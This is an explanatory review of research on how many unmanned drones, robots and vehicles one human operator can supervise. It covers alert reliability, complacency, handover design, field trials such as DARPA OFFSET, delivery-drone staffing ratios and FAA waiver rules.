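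Operators performed clearly better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception, probably because they had to look at each action before approving it. Their ratings of workload, awareness and trust did not show such a simple ranking, because they also depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the aid. With only twelve operators, the experiment could not reliably separate these influences.

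Dixon, Wickens and Chang compared flying one unmanned aircraft with flying two in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005). *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003), a technical report on the same design, gives fuller results. The 36 participants were student pilots with at least a private licence. They had to fly to ten places and report what was there, look for camouflaged bunkers on the way, and watch four gauges for failures.

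A third of the pilots steered by hand and read everything from the screen. Another third also steered by hand, but heard their instructions, and an alarm sounded whenever a gauge went out of range. The rest typed in coordinates, and an autopilot flew the aircraft there. Every pilot flew one mission with a single aircraft and another with two.

| Result | Aircraft | By hand | By hand, with alarm | Autopilot |
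|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 1 | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| | 2 | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Failures noticed | 1 | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| | 2 | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Time to notice a failure | 1 | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| | 2 | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |

Pilots with an autopilot and two aircraft found more bunkers than pilots who steered one aircraft by hand. Pilots could generally spot a bunker only by looking straight at it, and the autopilot freed them to do that. An audible alarm did not help them find bunkers, but it halved the time they took to notice a failure, and a second aircraft hardly lengthened that time. This fits the theory that sight and hearing draw on partly separate mental resources, so a person can listen for one thing while looking at another.

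However, operators do not always respond to an alarm they hear. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon, pilots who were busy inspecting a target gained little from the same kind of alarm. Wickens and colleagues call this cognitive lockup, but they could not tell whether the pilots were unable to switch tasks or chose to finish the inspection first.

Pilots steered two aircraft as accurately as one and reported on their assigned targets about equally well. They prioritised the work they considered most important, and their search for bunkers got worse. Evaluators who measured only the main task might therefore conclude that adding the second aircraft did not affect performance.

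### False alarms and missed alarms

The alarm in that experiment always worked. Real alerts can miss failures or give false alarms, and making an alert more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested both kinds of error with 39 student pilots, who each flew one aircraft on much the same mission.

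One group of pilots had no alert, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alert missed one of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, while the fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers described both imperfect alerts as 60 per cent reliable. They told the pilots which type of error to expect but not how often it would occur, and tracked where the pilots looked.

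| Result | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy with a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until the first look at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Bunkers found during quiet flight | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of quiet flight spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

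When busy, pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms detected fewer than half the failures, compared with 92 per cent for pilots with no alert. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alert group before responding, presumably to check that the failure was real. Every group caught every failure during quiet flight, so the imperfect alert impaired detection when pilots were too busy to check it, which is also when they most needed it.

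When the alert was prone to misses, pilots looked at the gauges as soon as it sounded, since it was usually right, but they also kept checking while it was silent. They spent more time on the gauges than pilots with no alert and found fewer bunkers, although that last difference was only marginally significant. Researchers use the word compliance for acting promptly when an alert sounds, and reliance for trusting its silence. The results suggest that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance.

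Each pilot had encountered only three errors of the main kind, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley used a simpler task with many more errors in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Over 80 half-minute trials, one group heard 32 false alarms, while another group's alert missed 32 of 40 failures.

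False alarms did more harm overall than misses. Students who heard false alarms were worse at telling real failures from normal readings than students with the miss-prone alert or no alert. They also followed the ball less accurately than the perfect-alert group even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they had stopped trusting the alert when it was silent too. This distrust was excessive, because their alert never missed a failure. Students with the miss-prone alert caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, but half of all trials contained a failure, so they had good reason to keep looking.

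Wickens and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an alert below about 70 per cent reliability is no longer useful. That threshold is a doubtful guide for a designer, because two alerts with the same reliability had such different effects. The reliability percentage also depends on how common failures are. Suppose a real failure occurs once in 1,000 flight hours and an alert catches it every time, but also sounds falsely once in 100 hours. The alert is correctly silent for almost all of the 1,000 hours, yet it gives ten false alarms for every true one. Operators could therefore come to ignore a very accurate alert, so the laboratory results may matter even for equipment much more reliable than a 60 per cent alert.

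### Complacency and being out of the loop

Complacency means checking automation too little because it has worked well so far. Pilots with a perfect alert looked at their gauges less than half as often as pilots without one. This was reasonable because the alert never failed, but the same habit would have been dangerous if it had. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) describe this as over-reliance that builds up when automation works reliably for a long time before its first failure.

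An operator's first encounter with an automation failure is difficult to study because each participant can be surprised only once, so an experiment with 20 people yields at most 20 first failures. Researchers who need more data stage more failures, but this teaches participants to check the automation. Experiments with frequent failures therefore probably underestimate complacency, and may overestimate the distrust that follows false alarms.

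In *Vigilance and Automation* (2019), Wohleber and colleagues found that people supervising several surveillance aircraft relied on the automation less as the session continued. Designers therefore cannot assume that a tired or bored operator will accept whatever the software proposes. Accuracy on the more demanding surveillance task also fell over time, especially when the automation was unreliable. Participants who felt more distressed performed worse in the demanding conditions, but personality traits did not predict performance.

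In the related out-of-the-loop problem, a person who no longer controls a process directly loses track of what it is doing, and so notices trouble late and takes over badly. This can happen even to someone who distrusts the automation, if the display shows too little.

Research on cars, where the driver sits on board, also gives mixed results. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some experiments found unsuitable mental workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Looking away is risky, but a driver who looks up still sees the road directly, whereas a remote operator who looks back at the screen may have to work out which vehicle it shows.

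### What more automation does on average

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and ranked the conditions in each by degree of automation. The degree rises when software takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more within a stage. The researchers then examined how performance changed with the degree of automation, both while the automation worked and when it failed.

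In Johnson's (2025) summary of the findings, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and recovery from failures. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. For an unmanned aircraft, this would be the step from showing that another aircraft is on a collision course to choosing a turn to avoid it.

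A pilot who only receives the analysis still has to think through the turn, and so has some idea of the traffic if the software stops working. This is a good argument for keeping people involved in choosing actions when they have time. But whether a design with less automation is safer overall depends on how often the automation fails.

Suppose that automating the choice of turn prevents one accident in every 10,000 flight hours while it works, but that the pilot's weaker grasp of the situation causes one additional accident in every 20 failures. The change then reduces accidents only if the automation fails less than once every 500 flight hours (10,000 ÷ 20). A meta-analysis of laboratory tasks can indicate that both effects exist, but a programme must estimate their size for its own vehicle.

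Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work at all. They hold that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple tasks, so they would rather observe complex work and derive design principles from it. Their caution is reasonable about the size of an effect, since a crew with colleagues, procedures and a telephone has more ways to compensate than a student with two tasks. It is less persuasive about the direction of the effect, because the experiments agree with Bainbridge's earlier description of the same loss of skill and awareness in real process plants.

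Narrow experimental settings are a problem across the field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 studies of people working with autonomous software. Most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited application to real operations. Few experiments resemble a long quiet shift, although *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) examined prolonged low workload among people supervising a network of unmanned vehicles.

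### Automation that changes during the mission

If high automation helps during routine work but hurts when it fails, one answer is to switch it on only when the operator needs it. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009). Participants identified targets from an aircraft, planned routes for a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. Some participants never had software to identify targets for them, some had it throughout, and others had it switched on only if they were missing too many changes on the map.

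Both forms of automation improved awareness and change detection and reduced workload. The adaptive version gave the larger benefit for detection and workload, even though it was not always on. It was triggered by the operator's performance, which is easy to measure when the researchers know exactly what changed on the map. In real operations, nobody may know until later that the operator has missed something.

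Bodily signals can also trigger automated help. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines them with behaviour to classify a person's mental workload while they work. Any trigger will sometimes be wrong, and adding help at the wrong moment is in effect a false alarm.

With adaptable automation, operators themselves decide how to delegate tasks. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues had people play capture-the-flag with teams of simulated robots. Operators could call a "play", a prepared manoeuvre that several robots carry out together, or steer robots by setting points on a map. They performed best when they could use both, though their workload was slightly higher. In a further experiment, the advantage of flexible control held with four robots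 but disappeared with eight. Choosing how to delegate takes effort, and an operator with a large team may not have time for it.

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, people supervised several vehicles while software suggested new plans at one of three rates. The fastest rate could cause high workload and worsen the whole system's performance. Operators who did badly often disagreed with the software about when a new plan was worth considering, and they tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. People who played video games were more inclined to work with the software.

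Cummings and Mitchell also found that computer advice distracted operators under pressure. When there was little to do, operators coped about equally well however much decision support they had. Both results support limiting how often software interrupts, although the right limit depends on how quickly the situation changes. For example, a five-minute-old plan may be fine for mapping a field but useless for following a moving car.

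### Handing control back

Every switch to manual control is a handover, whether the operator or the software starts it. *FleetScape*, the 2026 study of a mixed-reality display for drone supervision, describes handovers as among the most demanding moments in supervisory control, citing a 2024 literature review by Grindley and colleagues. *FleetScape* names two common failures. Operators may be out of the loop and intervene too late, or they may mistake which mode the vehicle is in and misjudge what it will do next.

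The *FleetScape* researchers changed the handover after pilots tried it. In early versions, the display automatically centred on the selected drone, turned to match it, zoomed in and followed it. This got pilots into manual control quickly but made them lose track of the other drones. The final version moves more gently and puts a marker above the selected drone. While a pilot flies one drone by hand, the others continue by themselves, and they return home or hold their position if they have a serious problem such as losing GPS. A pilot can take only one drone at a time, which avoids the worst overload but means that if two drones need manual help at once, one has to wait.

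More of the handover experiments have involved drivers. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Seat vibrations made drivers take over sooner, and drivers responded faster to a fixed pattern than to one that swept across the seat. Two-stage warnings left drivers more aware and less stressed than a single warning. In a comparison of seven combinations of sight, sound and vibration, drivers took over best when warnings used all three.

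A good takeover requires more than speed, however. In one of these experiments, drivers whose seats vibrated reacted faster but steered less steadily. This problem could be worse for a remote pilot, because link delay makes abrupt corrections harder to judge. The warning designs from the driving experiments are worth trying in a control station, but the reaction times do not apply there.

### Six pilots with 5, 10 and 15 drones

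Six drone pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore, took part in the main *FleetScape* experiment. Each wore a headset that displayed a miniature three-dimensional city with the drones moving around it. They had seven minutes to inspect five buildings by getting the drones to as many of 532 points as possible, while dealing with GPS failures and collision warnings.

Every pilot worked with all three fleet sizes, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not always favour the same size, which the Oregon State–Wing experiment did not do. They froze each mission three times, hid the display, and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. The fleet totals in the last row are the average per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

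| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for awareness of drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Score for awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rated by pilots, on a ten-point scale | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

As the fleet grew, pilots kept a fair idea of the mission but knew less about individual drones. One pilot rearranged routes with five drones to finish the small buildings first, but with a large fleet concentrated on keeping the drones safe and had little attention left for strategy. Another pilot repeatedly went through a mental checklist of the spread of the drones, the progress of each building, the warning sounds and the batteries.

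The researchers conclude that the practical limit is around ten drones. Their results suggest that it could be lower where safety depends on knowing the state of each drone, because nearly all of the decline in that awareness came between five and ten drones. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for real flights. One called ten "pushing it" and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The researchers also calculated a fan-out of 10.6, which they treat as an upper limit because real links and risks would lengthen each intervention.

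The fall in output per drone is weaker evidence of overload, because the mission had only 532 points to inspect. Fifteen drones could average at most 35.5 points each (532 ÷ 15), assuming that each point counts once, so their average of 32.1 was about 90 per cent of the maximum. Matching the five-drone fleet's average of 39.6 would have required 594 points. A test with more buildings would show whether the pilots or the shortage of points limited output per drone.

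Wing's pilots had coped with about 76 drones, but the number of problems they faced did not rise with the number of drones, whereas the number of GPS failures in *FleetScape* did. Data from six people over seven minutes are not enough to establish how many drones a pilot can handle, but the comparison is consistent with the view that the number of interventions matters more than the number of vehicles.

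The experiment also cannot show that the sand table helped, because nobody did the same job with an ordinary screen. Pilots liked the sand table and used it more than the flat map or the status list, but they had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded areas and fell back on the list. A 2017 meta-analysis by Hocraffer and Nam, which *FleetScape* cites, found that developers of drone swarms focused mostly on functions and less on usability. The pilots' suggestions included grouping the drones by building, planning take-off times in advance, and reporting only the problems that need a person.

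### Feeling where a hazard is

Wang and colleagues tested whether vibration could replace or support the screen when an operator watches for hazards. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University monitored one autonomous vehicle at a time, a car in some trials and a drone in others. After about ten seconds, a sound signalled a hazard and up to three other vehicles approached. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

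Participants did the task with camera views alone, with a vibrating vest alone while the screens were off, and with both. For the car, vibrations on the back indicated the direction of the hazard. For the drone, vibrations on the chest and abdomen also indicated whether the hazard came from above or below. After each trial, participants rated their workload and situation awareness.

| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
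|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Situation awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Awareness was significantly higher with the vest, with or without the screens, and workload did not differ significantly between the three displays. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is sufficient for hazard awareness, even though participants without the screens could see nothing. The way the awareness score works makes this conclusion doubtful.

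The score adds ratings of how well participants understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was. A person who receives less information may find the situation less demanding and so get a higher score. With the drone, participants scored 5.5 points higher using the vest alone than using the screens. The published averages imply that about 3.3 of those points came from lower demand and only 2.0 from better understanding. Across both vehicles, understanding improved significantly with the vest and screens together, but not with the vest alone.

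Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which this kind of self-rating reflected people's confidence, while questions asked during a pause measured what they knew. Participants' reports of the hazards could also have shown what they knew, but the published results cover only the ratings. The experiment therefore supports adding vibration to a screen much better than it supports removing the screen.

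Monitoring the drone produced lower awareness and higher workload than monitoring the car. Some of that difference may come from the test, because hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights but the car from only eight positions at one height. The drone also needed a more complicated vibration code. Every trial included a hazard announced by a sound, so the results provide little evidence about whether a vibrating vest would rouse someone who had watched an uneventful screen for three hours.

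### Directing vehicles in ordinary language

Large language models could reduce the work of entering commands. In *FlockGPT* (2024), Lykov and colleagues had people who had never controlled a drone swarm describe a shape to a language model, which arranged a simulated flock to match. Users built complex figures within a few attempts, and on average they recognised the flock's shapes 80 per cent of the time. This shows that beginners can get a swarm to do something they want, but the task was an easy test of a control method because a badly formed shape is harmless and easy to see.

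During a mission, a model could misinterpret an instruction and still produce a plan that looks sensible. For example, an operator might tell a fleet to stay north of a river until four o'clock, and the model might use the control station's time zone instead of the vehicles'. The route on the map would be correct, but the time would be wrong, and no alarm would sound. The operator would have to catch the error unaided, like the pilots whose alert missed failures, but such misses would be far rarer and would do less to keep the operator watchful.

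Checking each command would catch many such errors but use up some of the time saved. If an operator gives 200 commands in a shift, and each takes 5 seconds to speak instead of 25 seconds to enter through menus, the language model saves 67 minutes. Spending 10 seconds checking each interpretation would halve that saving. The rest is still worthwhile, but an operator who has seen several hundred correct interpretations may well stop checking. A realistic experiment would plant a few plausible misreadings over several days of work and count how many the operators approved, with a second group using menus for comparison.

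## Field trials and working fleets with several vehicles per operator

Field trials expose operators to problems that laboratory experiments usually leave out, such as failing radio networks, strong wind and robots that block one another. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran six field exercises in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). The last took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its question with an emphatic yes, although its data support a somewhat narrower claim.

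### One commander and about 100 robots

The robots were small drones and ground vehicles that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed tags that represented clues, civilians, enemies, explosives and a high-value target. Some tags could "neutralise" a robot over Bluetooth, stopping its task until a medic revived it.

The commander worked in a building with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan of "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building. The commander launched the plan in stages and added tactics as the robots found things. Software usually chose which robots to send, and each robot planned its own route and avoided obstacles. In a press release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments.

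The single commander still needed other people to lay out the robots, run the computer that passed on commands, and watch for danger in the streets. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and people had to change them by hand. A manpower estimate for a real unit would have to include all this work.

The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can direct about 100 vehicles over a shift, but weaker evidence that the same person can supervise 100 real ones at once. On 16 November, the commander had 91 real robots and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The next day a commander had more than 100 vehicles working at once, but they were all simulated, and simulated vehicles could not block one another or crash in the wind.

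### Measuring workload outside the laboratory

Two people took turns as commander. Both were developers who had worked on the system for four years, so they knew it far better than a newly trained soldier would. The researchers collected workload data in 12 shifts, eight of them in the mock town. Rain forced the other four into a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only simulated vehicles.

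The researchers estimated workload much as Adams later did in the simulator study with Wing's delivery pilots, using a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter. Neural networks converted the readings into estimates of cognitive, auditory, speech and physical workload, which the researchers combined every five seconds. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they filled in visual workload with an average from an IMPRINT task-network model. They calculated the overall score as:

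score = 100 × (measured components + averages for missing components) ÷ 70.4

The divisor, 70.4, is the highest workload in a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The overload threshold was again 60, and scores of 25 or less counted as underload.

Of 12,181 usable workload scores, 377 reached the overload threshold, which is 3.1 per cent, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total. The average was 46.6, and no score was low enough to count as underload. Wing's pilots averaged about 29 on a similar scale, which fits the fact that OFFSET commanders had to make more decisions.

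The 3 per cent figure is less precise than the number of scores suggests. One commander considered visual demands the largest part of the workload, but the method used a fixed average for them, so it could have missed overload when someone was searching a crowded display. Stress probably led it to overstate overload at other times, because stress raises heart rate and breathing. On 16 November, one commander's estimated physical workload reached 62.8 although the job involved little exertion. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

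The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33 out of 100, well below the sensor-based scores. During the visitors' observation period on 16 November, the commander reported high stress but fairly low workload while doing a great deal of work. Self-ratings alone would probably have made the job look easier than it was.

### What pushed commanders into overload

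The 16 November shift began in front of distinguished visitors, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. Dozens launched together and blocked one another. Commanders usually gave the robots time to resolve such jams themselves, but this commander intervened early to get them moving. During the 35-minute visit, 16 per cent of the scores were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. The highest score, 70.2, came when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been neutralised.

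The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The mobile network that connected the robots kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue tactics to simulated vehicles through a system the team had just restarted. Later in the shift, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, drones of one model began falling from the sky. The commander could not call the rest back until the display was receiving data again.

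The table shows seven of the 12 shifts, with the commanders labelled A and B. Vehicle numbers come mostly from the briefings before each shift.

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles planned | Commander | Average score | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | A | 51.9 | 9.5% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 real, 20 simulated | A | 44.4 | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | B | 50.5 | 7.7% |
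| 17th, 12:00 | 118 real, later other mixtures | B | 50.3 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 real | A | 41.7 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 real | B | 48.4 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | A, sharing command with B | 42.2 | 0% |

Commander A was overloaded most often with only 26 simulated vehicles and never with the largest fleet. This doesn't show that large fleets are easy to command, because on the last afternoon the two commanders divided the town and network failures left them waiting for long periods. The researchers had sensor data only for A, who felt that sharing command had reduced the workload. B felt that sharing had increased it, because the two had to talk more and work out whose instructions had caused events near the boundary between their areas.

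The shifts differed in mission, weather, equipment and commander, so comparing them cannot show how much work each extra robot adds. A planned comparison would need to repeat the same mission with perhaps 25, 50 and 100 robots, in a varied order and with more commanders. That would be expensive, and a network failure could still interrupt it.

Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles increased their workload. In some shifts the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same task, and commander A had to select only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people in the launch area. On another occasion the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date, and A described the team as "flying blind". These cases suggest that automatic vehicle assignment made the large fleet manageable, and that workload rose sharply when the commander could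 no longer trust it.

The tags were designed for cameras to recognise, which made detection unrealistically easy. Software looking for real people or explosives would make more mistakes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could increase the commander's workload, and the laboratory experiments on false alarms suggest that the errors could also slow the commander's responses.

### CODE and the underground robots

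*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes how another OFFSET team fielded its system at five urban training ranges over four years to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. OFFSET was one of several DARPA programmes that tried to reduce the number of operators. Another, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft (*GURU*, 2026). Some CODE trials took place without communications or GPS. Without communications, a commander can contribute only the instructions given beforehand, so a successful flight in those conditions is evidence about the automation and the planning more than about how many aircraft a person can supervise.

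DARPA's underground robot contest allowed each team one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed its robots to need very little supervision. In the first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for objects they found, and the original interface had not been designed for correcting these errors. The team also found it useful to let the supervisor send a robot to a chosen spot. The supervisor's workload grew substantially as the fleet became larger and more complex, but seemingly small improvements to the interface then greatly reduced it. The paper gives no workload measurements, but it is a good example of a field trial revealing a human task that the designers had hoped to avoid.

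### Delivery pilots at work

At the busiest times, a remote pilot at the drone delivery company Flytrex oversees up to ten six-rotor drones delivering within a three-mile radius in the Dallas area. These details come from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October 2026 *MIT Technology Review* profile of the pilot.

A Flytrex pilot follows each delivery from an operations centre, using GPS and other sensor data. The pilot does not steer the drones, but steps in if something goes wrong. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after take-off, and the pilot brought the drone back safely. Flytrex requires its pilots to have an FAA drone pilot's certificate and complete a training course of several weeks, so that they are ready to take over a drone if necessary.

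Wing's aircraft also complete normal flights without human action, and its pilots monitor whole service areas, which can be far away. According to Dallas Innovates' *Wing’s New Remote Operations Center Is Air Traffic Control for Its Drones*, Wing's centre near Dallas also helped manage flights in Virginia.

Drones from different companies now share airspace and exchange positions and plans through a traffic management network. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), a company press release, reports nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month. DroneDJ (2026) reports that Flytrex and Wing flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, often for more than ten hours a day. The network resolved every potential conflict automatically, and there were no airspace incidents.

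This is encouraging, and it removes a task that would quickly overwhelm a pilot with ten drones. But a month without an incident is a short test for a rare event. If nothing goes wrong in n independent flights, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 flights a month, that is 3 in 10,000, or three incidents a month. Showing that the rate was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without an incident, or about 30 months at the same pace. Even then, the result would apply only to conflicts between drones that share their positions, and not to conflicts with light aircraft that don't broadcast theirs.

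The Flytrex pilot's figure of ten is a peak reported by one person. To judge whether pilots can handle ten drones comfortably, researchers would need to know how many drones each pilot had in the air from minute to minute, how often the pilot intervened, how long each intervention took and how long the drone had waited for it. Fan-out models need the same data, and delivery companies could probably extract most of it from their logs. Published accounts instead tend to report total flights and successes, which mostly reflect how well the automation works on ordinary days.

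Companies also describe their ratios in ways that understate the staff they need. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has FAA permission for one pilot to operate six at once. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports the company's calculation that one pilot can therefore support at least 18 installed systems, because each drone flies for up to eight hours a day. The calculation (6 × 24 ÷ 8 = 18) works only if flights are spread evenly around the clock, which they would not be if a storm set off alarms at many sites.

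The calculation also counts systems per seat rather than per employee. If staffing a seat around the clock takes 5.25 people, as in the automatic landing example, 18 systems per seat is about 3.4 per employed pilot, not counting the people who repair the drones.

### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Robotaxi companies also employ remote workers, who usually advise the car rather than drive it. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, the car stops and sends a remote worker its camera images with a request to go around. The worker confirms that the van is parked or suggests a path, but the car's software still handles steering, braking and detecting cyclists. In remote driving, by contrast, a person controls the steering and brakes over a radio link.

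Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second, so a remote driver with that much delay would brake about seven metres late. When a remote assistant advises a stationary car, half a second makes almost no difference. Remote assistance therefore suits a shared pool of workers, each of whom takes the next request from any car.

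Wrong advice can still be dangerous. A worker who joins midway through a situation may see less than the car's sensors detect, or may misunderstand the car's request. The software should be able to reject a suggestion that would cause a collision, but it may not detect the danger if it requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

The number of workers required depends on how often the cars need help. Suppose each car needs one minute of help every two hours. Then 60 cars generate 30 minutes of work an hour, which keeps one worker busy half the time. But if a power cut turned off a district's traffic lights, 20 of those cars might need help within the same minute. One worker would take 20 minutes to help them all, and the waiting cars could block the streets. The average ratio of cars to workers does not show this risk, so a regulator should also ask for the longest waits and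 the plan for when many cars need help at once. A company might need far fewer reserve staff if it moves its cars out of the affected area early or lets them handle junctions with unlit signals without a worker's confirmation.

### Directing aircraft from a fighter

In recent US trials, crews aboard fighters have each directed one or two unmanned jets. This is fewer than a delivery pilot's ten drones, but the fighter pilot must also fly the fighter, follow the radar and talk to other crews, which may leave only a few seconds at a time for the unmanned aircraft. In that time, the pilot can realistically give only a short instruction, such as to search an area or return to formation, and must leave the flying to the aircraft's software.

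Demonstrating that an unmanned aircraft receives and carries out the pilot's instructions is a necessary first step, but it does not show that the pilot can manage the extra aircraft in combat, when flying and managing it both become hardest. As in the laboratory experiments with two aircraft, performance might suffer outside the main task, for example through a late response to a radar warning. A useful trial would have the same crews fly comparable missions with and without unmanned aircraft, and include some in which an unmanned aircraft fails during an engagement.

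### How US civil rules set the number

Part 107 of the US aviation rules, which governs most small commercial drones, allows one person to operate only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Tempest Droneworx notes that most multi-drone flights involve identical aircraft working together on a single task, such as a light show. Their movements are programmed in advance, so many drones may require few decisions from the pilot.

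The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing allowed one pilot to operate up to 50 drones between May and August 2025. It applied only in areas restricted to people taking part in the operation, so it did not cover ordinary home deliveries. The drones had to follow planned routes inside an electronic boundary, and each needed an independent system to end its flight safely if its controls failed. The waiver also required that a failure in one drone not interfere with the others.

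Several conditions concerned the pilot directly. The display had to show each drone's position, height, speed, direction, battery condition, control link strength and GPS signal strength. Alerts had to warn of a lost link, a breach of the boundary, an intrusion or declining performance. Training had to cover abnormal procedures, avoiding other aircraft and teamwork. These requirements are sensible, but if each drone triggers its own alert, the pilot could get 50 warnings at once when all 50 drones lose GPS together.

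Other approvals allow far fewer drones per pilot. Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* describes waivers for one pilot to operate up to four. Drones over 55 pounds need a different kind of approval. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) concerns a request by the farm-drone maker Hylio to have one pilot operate up to three of these heavier drones without a separate visual observer.

| Operation | Drones per pilot | Basis of the number |
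|---|---|---|
| Hylio, heavy farm drones | 3 | FAA exemption |
| Skydio, drones operated remotely from docks | 4 | FAA waivers |
| Sunflower Labs, security drones | 6 | FAA waiver |
| Flytrex, deliveries | 10 | One pilot's busiest periods |
| Wing, restricted areas in 2025 | 50 | FAA waiver |

A company applies for the number of drones per pilot it wants, and the FAA judges whether its precautions are adequate for that operation. Deciding case by case lets the FAA account for differences in hazard, such as between a heavy drone spraying crops and a light one above an area closed to the public. An approved ratio therefore shows what the FAA accepted in particular conditions, not the most drones a pilot could handle. For the same reason, the differences between ratios cannot be used to rank pilots or their control stations.

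In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal replaces the pilot with two other roles. The agency wrote that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). It received more than a million comments on the proposal (FAA, 2025).

The operations supervisor would have final authority for the safety of all the company's unmanned aircraft. The flight coordinator would have "tactical oversight" of the flights, a role that Pilot Institute, a training company, compares to that of a traditional pilot in command. Supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise. The FAA would not certify those qualifications, and the company would have to make sure that its supervisors were suitable. This would shift much of the responsibility for personnel and training from the regulator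 to the employer, which knows its own system best but also saves money by employing fewer or less experienced people.

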